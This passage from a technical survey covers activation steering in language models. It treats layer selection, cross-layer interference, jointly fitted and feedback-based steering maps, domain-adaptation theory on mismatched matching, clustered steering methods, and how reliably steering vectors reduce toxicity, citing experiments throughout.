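Several results suggest changing layers near the middle. Panickssery and colleagues' best layer in Llama 2 was about layer 13 of 32. *TopoSteer* (2026) used difference-of-means steering on an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters and also 32 layers. Steering at early layers barely changed performance, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers made it worse.

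One exception is Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, which worked best much nearer the start of its model. Changing the wrong layer can make performance worse, as the *TopoSteer* result shows, so most researchers search over layers.

Raj searches for a layer in two stages for each behaviour. The first stage steers every layer at strengths 1 and −1 and finds the layer where the results differ most. The second tests that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, at eight strengths between −2 and 2. In a 32-layer model, this takes 118 different steered runs over the validation questions, while testing every layer at all eight strengths would take 256. Raj then adds each layer's best increase in the behaviour to its best decrease and picks the layer with the largest total. This favours layers that work in both directions. A layer with an increase of 0.08 and a decrease of 0.08 beats one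 with an increase of 0.12 and a decrease of 0.02, although the second would be better for someone who only wants more of the behaviour.

*TopoSteer* tries to avoid the search by scoring each layer from the geometry of the contrast sets' activations. The user has already recorded these activations to calculate the steering vector, so the scoring needs no trial steering.

Even a careful search for a single layer finds only the one that works best on average across prompts. For each training prompt, *Where to Steer* (2026) finds the layer where steering has the most effect, then trains a small predictor to choose a layer for new prompts. It reports better alignment than using one fixed layer. A related method in the same comparison predicts a new steering vector for each prompt, and it can read the prompt from one layer and edit another. So the layer where information about the prompt is easiest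 to find may not be the best one to edit.

The layer may also affect whether the model recovers from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that correct themselves while being steered. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, self-correction was easier to observe with steering at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50. The researchers hypothesize that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process the disturbance and correct it. They chose layer 33 because it showed the effect well, so the comparison doesn't establish which layer is best for steering.

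### Edits at different layers interfere

If one layer isn't enough, the obvious next step is to steer at all of them. If a block adds $F(x)$ to the residual stream and we add $v$ before it, the stream after the block changes by

$$v+\left[F(x+v)-F(x)\right]$$

A vector added at one layer passes to the next, along with the change it causes in the block's output. A vector or map that we fitted to the next layer's original activations is then wrong.

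In the earlier example, a channel has mean 5 in the source texts and 2 in the target texts. Suppose the same gap exists at two neighbouring layers. If the layers' steering vectors are fitted separately, each adds −3. The first edit brings the mean to 2, and if the block between the layers passes this change on without altering it, the second edit takes the mean to −1. If the vectors are fitted in sequence, with the first edit applied before the second vector is fitted, the second vector is zero because the gap has already closed.

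One test in the LinEAS experiments, described below, shows how badly this can go. It used contrastive activation addition at strength 1, with each steering vector computed from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

| Model | Layers steered | Toxic continuations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 4.00% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | middle layer | 4.93% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | all | 0.80% | 26.9% |
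| Qwen-7B | none | 3.92% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-7B | middle layer | 4.00% | 73.5% |
| Qwen-7B | all | 1.20% | 48.6% |

Steering the middle layer had no clear effect on toxicity, though a higher strength might have helped. Steering every layer reduced toxicity but left Gemma barely above the 25% chance level on MMLU. A model that writes nonsense also scores well on toxicity. Some of the damage came from noisy vectors, since Gemma scored 46.4% on MMLU when each set had 1,024 sentences.

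AcT, the scale-and-shift method, fits its maps in sequence for this reason. Rodríguez and colleagues compared this with fitting each map separately on the unsteered model and found that fitting in sequence brought small gains. For a mean shift after Gemma's normalization layers, toxicity was 0.62% when the maps were fitted separately and 0.54% when they were fitted in sequence, a difference well within the variation between runs.

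*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) later found a larger benefit from sequential fitting. With a mean shift, it lowered toxicity from 1.12% to 0.68% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% in Llama 3 8B. With the scale-and-shift map, it made little difference, and the two toxicity rates in Gemma were 0.95% and 1.00%. This may be because scaling limits the overshoot, which leaves less for sequential fitting to correct. In the example, if the target's standard deviation is a third of the source's, applying the scale-and-shift map twice takes the mean from 5 to the target of 2 and then to 1, whereas two mean shifts take it to −1.

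In a language model, fitting runs from the first layer to the last, because a late edit can't affect earlier layers during the same pass. Whitening and coloring runs in the opposite order, starting at the deepest layer. Each deep edit redraws the picture and so changes the shallow statistics.

### Which part of a block?

A block contains several places to intervene, and for AcT the choice mattered more than the order of fitting. Rodríguez and colleagues report these results for the scale-and-shift map in Gemma-2-2B:

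| Where the map acts | Toxicity (unsteered 4.17%) | Truthfulness (unsteered 21.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| attention layers | 0.90% | 21.7% |
| MLP layers | 1.30% | 21.9% |
| normalization after attention and MLP layers | 0.56% | 22.5% |
| all normalization layers | – | 26.0% |

Their explanation, which they call naive, is that centring and scaling keep the source and target activations within a reasonable range, which makes the map more reliable. Only scaling can apply here, because normalization in Gemma and Llama models doesn't subtract the mean. Part of the advantage could also come from making more edits, since each Gemma block has more normalization layers than attention or MLP layers.

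The finding doesn't carry over to every model. With 32 sentences per set, AcT lowered toxicity in DeepSeek-7B from 4.30% to 2.23% when applied to attention outputs, but raised it to 5.62% when applied to the layers called "post-attention normalization". In Gemma, the layer with that name normalizes attention's output before it is added to the residual stream, but in DeepSeek-7B it normalizes the input to the MLP.

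### Fitting all the layers together

LinEAS, from the same Apple group, trains every map at once, so that each also allows for what later layers do with its output. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, keep AcT's multiplier $\omega$ and constant $\beta$ for each channel, but replace the layer-by-layer formulas with one loss:

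$$C=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^{\ell j}_{(i)}-b^{\ell j}_{(i)}\right)^2$$

For layer $\ell$ and channel $j$, $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest activation among the source texts, with all maps up to that layer applied, and $b_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest among the target texts in the unsteered model. Backpropagation calculates how each map affects the loss at its own layer and at every later one. Training therefore penalizes a map that lowers the loss at its own layer but raises it at later ones. The model's weights stay fixed.

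A second term can select which layers and channels to edit:

$$\gamma\sum_\ell\left[\lambda_1\left(\|\omega_\ell-1\|_1+\|\beta_\ell\|_1\right)+\lambda_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\left(\|\omega_\ell-1\|_2+\|\beta_\ell\|_2\right)\right]$$

The term penalises departures from $\omega=1$ and $\beta=0$, where the map does nothing. Its first part sums absolute values and switches off individual channels. Its second part uses the Euclidean norm of the layer's vector of $d_\ell$ values and can switch off the whole layer. In effect, each training step reduces this norm by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a norm of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and a norm of 0.08 becomes zero.

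With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut toxicity in Gemma-2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%. AcT cut it to 1.60%, and inference-time intervention to 1.17%. LinEAS also matched reinforcement learning that used the toxicity classifier itself as the reward (0.83%). LinEAS lowered the model's MMLU score from 53.0% to 52.2% and took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for AcT.

$\gamma$ was zero for this result, so the selection term had no effect. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues raised $\gamma$ until the maps changed only about 1% of the activations. Toxicity stayed about as low, while perplexity and MMLU improved.

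The advantage of joint training depends on the amount of data. With 1,024 sentences per set, inference-time intervention reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.30%, compared with 0.95% for LinEAS and 1.07% for AcT. With that much data, LinEAS and AcT had similar results on the other three models. Joint training seems most useful when examples are scarce or when the user doesn't know where to intervene. At the layers where AcT had raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity to 5.62%, LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%.

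### Feedback across layers

Nguyen and colleagues borrow a solution from engineering, where a controller repeatedly measures an error and corrects it. They treat the layers as moments in time. The error $r_k$ at layer $k$ is the difference of means that remains after the edits to earlier layers, and the steering vector is

$$u_k=K_p\,r_k+K_i\sum_{j<k}r_j+K_d\,(r_k-r_{k-1})$$

Sequential mean shifts use only the first term, and the next block can reopen the gap that an edit closed. If each block adds 1 to the gap, a mean shift removes 1 at every layer, but the gap is 1 again at the next. The second term adds up past errors. With $K_p=1$ and $K_i=0.1$, the sum grows towards 10, so the second term's contribution grows towards 1, which cancels the next block's effect in advance. The third term reduces overshooting.

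In this example, about a tenth of the gap remains after 20 layers, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26. Guarantees about the error's long-run value may therefore be of little use for a real model.

In the experiments, the controller reduced toxicity to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.68% for sequential mean shifts, and to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.21%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The user must also set three constants. The feedback operates only while the vectors are being fitted, because the error is an average over the contrast sets. Every new prompt therefore gets the same vectors, however far its activations are from the target.

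### Is early style and late content?

The evidence doesn't support this rule for transformers. The best layers reported in the original steering papers suggest the reverse. Steering worked best 13% of the way through the model for the wedding topic, at about 41% for behaviours such as sycophancy, and at 56 to 63% for Konen and colleagues' writing styles. These figures come from different models and methods, so they don't establish an order either.

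In LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues trained maps for five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing) in Gemma-2-2B, with a penalty that selects layers. The maps for all five relied on the same few layers, but the form of the penalty determined which ones. They were layers 14 to 16 when the penalty favoured a few channels per layer, and layers 5, 8 and 9 when it favoured whole layers. If two different sets of layers can both work well for the same concepts in one model, neither set is simply where those concepts are located.

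There is also less reason to expect such an order in a language model. VGG-19 is built so that early activations depend on a few pixels and late ones on large patches. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any earlier token even at the first layer, and the residual stream has the same number of channels throughout. Style in text also ranges in scale, from tone, which may depend on single words, to the structure of an argument, which extends over paragraphs.

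MixStyle's plots suggest that a better way to choose layers is to check what each layer's statistics distinguish. Someone steering for formality could measure how well each layer's activations separate formal from informal texts, and how well they separate texts by topic. A layer that separates texts by formality but not by topic is a sensible candidate, though only a steering test can show whether editing it works.

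## When does matching align the wrong things?

Matching can do harm even at a well-chosen layer. Two sets of activations can have the same mean, the same covariance and even the same distribution while the cats in one line up with the dogs in the other. In domain adaptation, this happens when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, or when the same feature value goes with different labels. Steering has a related problem, because a behaviour can take several forms and a single vector moves them all in the same way. Newer methods move each form separately, with better reported results, but much of the improvement may come from a better single vector.

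### How a correct classifier gets worse

Suppose a classifier uses one feature, which averages −1 for negative examples and +1 for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both classes. It labels everything above 0 positive and is wrong 2.3% of the time. Half of the source examples are positive, so the source mean is 0. In the target domain, 90% are positive, so the mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Nothing else differs, so the unchanged classifier would still be wrong on only 2.3% of target examples.

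Matching the means subtracts 0.8 from every target value. The positive examples now average 0.2, which is 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, and 34.5% of them fall below it. The negative examples average −1.8, and almost all stay below the threshold, where they belong. The target error is now 0.9 × 34.5%, or about 31%.

Matching more statistics doesn't help. If we match the standard deviation too, as AdaBN does, the values move away from 0 but none crosses it, so the error stays at 31%. Matching the whole distribution raises the error to 40%. Half of the source values lie below 0, so half of the matched target values must too, although only 10% of the target examples are negative.

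Negative transfer is the usual term for adaptation that leaves a classifier worse on the target domain than no adaptation. AdaBN's slight loss of accuracy on Amazon pictures was an example.

The same gap between means can call for opposite treatment. A target mean of 0.8 could also come from a balanced domain in which a new sensor adds 0.8 to every value. The unadapted classifier would then be wrong 17% of the time, and subtracting 0.8 would bring the error back to 2.3%.

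### What a small target error requires

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ of any classifier $h$ from a chosen class $\mathcal H$, such as all thresholds on one feature:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda$$

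- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's error on the source domain.
- $\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the distance between the domains. For any two classifiers in the class, compare how often they disagree on source examples and on target examples. The distance is the largest gap for any pair. Estimating it takes no labels.
- The square root allows for sampling error. It shrinks as the number $m$ of unlabelled examples from each domain grows, and it is larger for more flexible classifiers, whose flexibility $v$ measures. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
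- $\lambda$ is the combined error, source plus target, of the classifier $h^*$ that does best on both domains together.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ plus $\lambda$.

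In the example with 90% positive targets, ignoring sampling error, the terms are:

| | Target left alone | Whole distribution matched |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Distance | 38.2% | 0% |
| $\lambda$ | 4.1% | 40.0% |
| Upper limit on target error | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Actual target error | 2.3% | 40.0% |

Matching removes the distance but raises $\lambda$ by almost as much. A developer would see the first two terms improve but not the rise in $\lambda$, because calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, similarly object to using such results to justify matching, because the results hold for fixed features, whereas training changes the features and can destroy information the classifier needs.

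### Perfect matching with large errors

Matching can fail even when the class proportions agree. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source values are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with those above −0.5 labeled positive. Target values are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with those below 1.5 labeled positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is always right.

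Suppose we add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. Both domains then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every statistic matches. But the positive examples occupy the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier is therefore right about each value in one domain and wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

A mean shift also pairs the classes incorrectly. It adds 2 to every source value, which is the optimal transport map between these two distributions. The map $x\mapsto1-x$ produces the same target distribution and pairs the classes correctly, but its average squared distance is larger, about 4.33 compared with 4. Moving activations as little as possible is therefore a sensible default, but it can pair the classes incorrectly.

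When the proportions differ, perfect matching makes some error unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier calls the same share of examples positive in each. The true shares in the earlier example are 50% and 90%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit that also covers imperfect matching:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

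Here $Y$ stands for the labels, $Z$ for the features, and $d_{JS}$ for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. In the example, it guarantees a combined error of at least 7.3%, while direct counting gives 40%. The limit also holds when the two domains go through different transformations, so it applies to methods like CORAL, which transform only the source.

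Zhao and colleagues then looked for the effect in three digit-image datasets with different proportions of each digit. They used domain-adversarial training (DANN), in which one network learns to tell the domains apart while another learns features that prevent it from doing so. In all four source-target pairs, target accuracy peaked within 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but ordinary overtraining could produce the same pattern.

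### Matching class by class

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes matching each class separately, so that target positives line up with source positives. If the features of every class have the same distribution in both domains, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class. In the example, this bound is about 4.6%.

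The target labels are missing, so a program can't match the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate how much more common each class is in the target than in the source, and weight the source examples accordingly. Let $C_{ab}$ be the share of source examples that belong to class $b$ and that the classifier assigns to class $a$, and let $\mu_a$ be the share of target examples that it assigns to class $a$. The weights are then

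$$w=C^{-1}\mu$$

The classifier in the example labels 88.2% of target examples positive. The formula gives a weight of 1.8 for positive examples and 0.2 for negative ones, which are the true ratios. With these weights, the source mean is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. This equals the target mean, so no shift is needed.

The estimate relies on each class already looking the same in both domains. If a sensor had added 0.8 to a balanced target instead, the extra positive predictions would raise the estimated share of positives to 68%, even though the true share is 50%. In practice, the method updates the weights throughout training while learning features that make each class look more alike across domains.

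Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested it on VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. They then made the source unbalanced by keeping only 30% of the examples in half the classes.

| Accuracy on the target | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Unbalanced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |

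With the unbalanced source, ordinary DANN lost most of its benefit, and reweighting recovered much of it. These results use the best accuracy reached during training, which favours ordinary DANN because its accuracy can fall later.

In an experiment on digits with an unbalanced source, DANN reached 83.2% accuracy. Using the true class weights in the classification loss raised this only to 84.5%, while using them in the matching loss raised it to 94.4%. Matching the wrong proportions therefore hurt accuracy much more than training the classifier on unbalanced data did.

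Another reply, from Johansson and colleagues, is that identical feature distributions are often far too strict a requirement. A weaker one is that target features fall in regions that source features also cover, in whatever proportions. The example with 90% positive targets meets it without any adaptation.

### When a behaviour takes several forms

Contrast sets can also differ in their mixture of topics, and the difference of means will include that topic shift. But a single vector can be wrong even if the mixtures are identical. Suppose three quarters of the toxic comments are insults, with activations around (0, 0), and one quarter are threats, around (10, 0). Their harmless counterparts are harsh criticism, around (0, 3), and warnings, around (10, −3), in the same proportions. The difference of means is (0, 1.5). Adding it moves insults halfway to criticism but moves threats away from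 warnings.

Moving each form separately requires knowing which activations belong to which form. Vision researchers had the same problem with unlabelled domains, such as photos and drawings mixed in web search results. Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, recover the domains by clustering the channel means and standard deviations from early layers, which are borrowed from style transfer, because ordinary features would tend to group the images by object. Their classifier did better with the resulting groups than with human domain labels.

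Abdullaev and colleagues apply clustering to steering in a method called CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering). It has three steps:

1. Split the activations of each contrast set into clusters. Source cluster $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and contains a share $p_i$ of the source activations. Target cluster $j$ has mean $\nu_j$ and share $q_j$.
2. Pair the clusters by optimal transport. The result is a table $\pi$, in which $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of activations that go from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Its rows add up to the $p_i$ and its columns to the $q_j$. The calculation favours pairs of nearby clusters, but an extra term spreads each cluster over several targets.
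3. Give each source cluster a displacement towards the average of its targets, and move a new activation $x$ by a mixture of these displacements:

$$D_i=\frac1{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\nu_j-\mu_i,\qquad x'=x+\alpha\sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i$$

The weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1. Each is proportional to the cluster's size times a factor that shrinks as $x$ gets farther from $\mu_i$. In the example, insults would move by about (0, 3) and threats by about (0, −3).

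Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with AcT, the scale-and-shift map, editing every layer in sequence:

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, AcT | Toxicity, CHaRS | Wikipedia perplexity, AcT | Wikipedia perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.36 | 10.61 |

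CHaRS left less toxicity in all three models, though on Gemma the difference was within the variation between runs. It also raised perplexity more, so the lower toxicity may just reflect stronger steering. The toxicity test did not include a plain mean shift, which worked about as well as AcT in tests by Rodríguez and colleagues.

The method also steered the image generator FLUX.1 towards "cyberpunk" and "sketch" styles. In a survey of 44 people, 79% of choices favoured CHaRS over AcT for matching the sketch style, but only 54% did for cyberpunk, close to an even split. For keeping the content, 63% favoured CHaRS with sketch and 60% with cyberpunk. But one of the paper's examples shows content being lost. The prompt asks for a man in front of some horses, and the horses turn into cars as the strength increases. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning, since both are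 means of transport.

### Why many vectors can act like one

In *One Vector or Many?*, from October 2026, Illia Makarov proves that the displacements in CHaRS, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means. Multiplying $D_i$ by $p_i$ and adding up over the clusters gives

$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij}\Big)\nu_j-\sum_i p_i\mu_i=\sum_j q_j\nu_j-\sum_i p_i\mu_i=m_T-m_S$$

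The second equality holds because the columns of $\pi$ add up to the $q_j$. The third holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole set, $m_T$ for the target and $m_S$ for the source.

The pairing drops out completely. In the example, the correct pairing gives 0.75 × (0, 3) + 0.25 × (0, −3) = (0, 1.5). If both toxic clusters instead go to the overall harmless mean at (2.5, 1.5), the displacements are (2.5, 1.5) and (−7.5, 1.5), and their weighted average is again (0, 1.5). Writing $\Delta$ for the difference of means, the movement of a token at strength 1 differs from $\Delta$ by

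$$\sum_i\left(w_i(x)-p_i\right)D_i$$

So a clustered map can differ from ordinary steering only where a token's weights differ from the cluster sizes.

At the default settings in the released CHaRS code for toxicity, CHaRS differs little from steering with the difference of means. The code groups the average activations of texts into four clusters, but then steers individual tokens. Averages vary less than single tokens, so the four cluster means lie close together and far from any one token. Makarov found that the average movement differed from the difference of means by only 0.7 to 2.7% of its length. With steering at one layer and strength 2, the two methods produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts.

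Makarov also ran the authors' code at every layer and compared it with adding the difference of means at every layer. Eight equivalence tests covered two models (Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B), two strengths, and both toxicity and perplexity. An equivalence test is stricter than failing to find a difference, because the whole uncertainty interval must lie within limits fixed in advance, here 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. All eight tests passed, with toxicity differing by between −1.6% and +3.1% and perplexity by at most 0.3%.

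The published advantage of CHaRS over AcT on Gemma was 21%, about twice the toxicity limit. These tests don't cover Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models on which Abdullaev and colleagues reported larger gains.

### A map that does treat tokens differently

The proof also indicates how to build a clustered map that differs from ordinary steering. Makarov fitted one with 32 clusters on about 30,000 individual tokens per contrast set, and made the weights fall off much faster with distance. Makarov also made the pairing sharper, so that each toxic cluster was matched mainly to one or two harmless ones. This "selective" map steers a single layer, halfway through the network.

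A second map used the same clusters and pairing, but its weights barely depended on distance and it counted every cluster equally, regardless of size. It therefore shifts all tokens by almost the same vector, but that vector is not the difference of means. In the example with insults and threats, equal counting would average (0, 3) and (0, −3) to zero, whereas the difference of means is (0, 1.5).

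At strength 3, the average toxicity of the continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| Difference of means | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Nearly constant map | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Selective map | 0.015 | 0.020 |

Toxicity was 39% lower with the selective map than with the difference of means on Gemma, and 61% lower on Granite. Across different random starts for the clustering, the reduction ranged from 37 to 39% on Gemma and from 51 to 61% on Granite. At strength 1, the selective map had no significant advantage. The result held with two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma.

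At equal strength, the selective map produced somewhat less fluent text than the difference of means. But the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to reach the same low toxicity, and its perplexity was then higher than the selective map's. The selective map also reduced toxicity more after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits and so changes its activations slightly. With 8-bit and 4-bit weights, it left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 56 to 60% less on Granite.

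The pairing matters much more once tokens receive different treatment. When Makarov gave the selective map the blurrier pairing from the CHaRS code, its text collapsed into repeated fragments at strength 3, and this broken text also scored as less toxic. A blurry pairing sends every cluster towards nearly the same point, as when both toxic forms in the example go to (2.5, 1.5). That pushes tokens sideways and removes what distinguishes them. This may be why the text broke down, but no experiment tested it.

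### Is input-dependent steering needed?

These results don't establish that the selective map does better because it treats tokens differently from one another. On Gemma, the nearly constant map achieved about four fifths of the selective map's improvement over the difference of means, and the remaining gap was within the margin of error. On Granite, it achieved about half, and the selective map was clearly better. But the two maps differ both in how their weights depend on distance and in whether cluster size counts, and either difference could contribute to the remaining advantage.

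The nearly constant map pushes 4 to 10% further along the difference of means and in a slightly different direction. A single better-chosen vector, at a suitable strength, might therefore provide much of the benefit.

There is also little sign that the selective map works by separating insults from threats. Its clusters mostly group tokens by their role in the text, such as function words or profanity, rather than by the subject of the comment. Compared with the difference of means, it pushes typical toxic words only 1 to 6% harder in the intended direction, and it pushes function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less.

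The evidence covers one behaviour in two models of about 2 billion parameters, and Makarov chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts as the final test. Input dependence could matter more when different forms of a behaviour need opposite corrections, as in the example, or when a vector's effect varies widely between prompts. A simple test would be to add the selective map's average movement to every token as a constant vector. If this removed as much toxicity as the map at the same fluency, the clusters would be useful for finding a vector but unnecessary during generation.

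## How well do the methods hold up on new inputs and against simpler ones?

Steering vectors push the model's output in the wrong direction on a sizeable minority of prompts, and prompting the model with an instruction usually gives a better balance between the intended change and unintended damage. Vision methods had similar problems. Recomputing statistics on the test images can restore a classifier's accuracy or ruin it, depending on which images are batched together. Specialised training methods were hardly better than ordinary training once every method received the same tuning.

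### Normalizing with the test images

AdaBN replaces a network's stored means and standard deviations with those of the target domain. Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this at test time, using only the images at hand, and kept some of the stored statistics:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

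Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored mean gets. The variance follows the same rule. Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. ResNet-50's error fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100%. As with the new satellite sensors, much of the damage shifts and rescales whole channels, which statistics from the test images can undo.

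*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu et al., 2023) identified three conditions in which batch statistics fail: small batches, mixtures of different shifts, and images that arrive sorted by class. Suppose a channel averages 5 for dogs and 1 for everything else. In a batch with 10% dogs, the mean is 1.4, and subtracting it leaves 3.6 for dogs and −0.4 for the rest. If the images are sorted, the mean is 5 in a batch of only dogs and 1 in a batch of only cats, so subtracting it leaves 0 for both animals and the channel no longer separates them. A very small batch can easily have the same problem by chance. With mixed shifts, half of the images might raise a channel by 4 and the other half lower it by 4. The batch mean then stays the same, so normalization corrects neither half.

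Networks with group or layer normalization, which computes statistics within each image, were more stable. But when a method also updated weights during testing, a few noisy images with large gradients could still make these networks give every image the same label.

A steering vector avoids these batch problems because the developer calculates it in advance.

### Ordinary training as a competitor

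*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for training a classifier to work on an unseen domain. Every method used the same network and tried the same number of randomly drawn settings. In the published version, ordinary training on the pooled source images averaged 66.6% accuracy over seven datasets. The best method, CORAL used as a training penalty, averaged 67.5%, less than a point higher.

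CORAL's small lead didn't hold on the tumour task in *WILDS*. It reached 59.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training, though repeated runs of both varied by several points. *SWAD* (Cha and colleagues, 2021) achieved a larger gain without matching any statistics. It averaged the weights from many points in a single ordinary training run, which raised average accuracy on five of the seven datasets from about 63% to 67%.

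### The same vector on different prompts

Early steering papers mostly reported averages over all test questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question separately. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. Their measure compares the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

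$$m=\text{logit}(y_+)-\text{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. They calculated $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question.

Slopes varied widely from question to question within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. A positive average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1.

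Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" each stood for the target behaviour equally often, which keeps the letter out of the vector. But the same vector still often moved the model further when the target answer had one letter rather than the other. The favoured letter differed between datasets, and many datasets showed a similar preference between "Yes" and "No".

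They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the question. Datasets where steering worked well without the added text were mostly the ones where it worked well with it (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the effect was smaller on average with the text. Vectors carried over somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

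### Which behaviours will steer reliably?

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 36 of these behaviours with Llama 2. At strength 1, the vector lowered $m$ for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two properties of the contrast sets predicted reliability. One is how well the individual differences agree in direction. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both average (1, 0), so the steering vectors are identical. But the cosine between each difference and the vector is 0.98 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher cosines, and it moved the model the wrong way on fewer questions.

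The other property is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. For behaviours that steered well, the two groups barely overlapped. Both checks use activations that a developer has already recorded, so they need almost no extra computation.

More examples of the same kind probably won't fix an unreliable vector. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but vectors from 200 to 500 examples were almost identical (cosine above 0.99). They had used 250 examples, so the vectors that failed were already well estimated. Rewording the training prompts didn't help much either. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but on average they worked about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis, concludes that a single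 added vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where a lower $m$ doesn't always change the answer. For example, if $m$ falls from 4 to 3, the model still strongly prefers the target answer.

### Prompting and fine-tuning do better on open-ended text

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with its competitors on written answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and tried to work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

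$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

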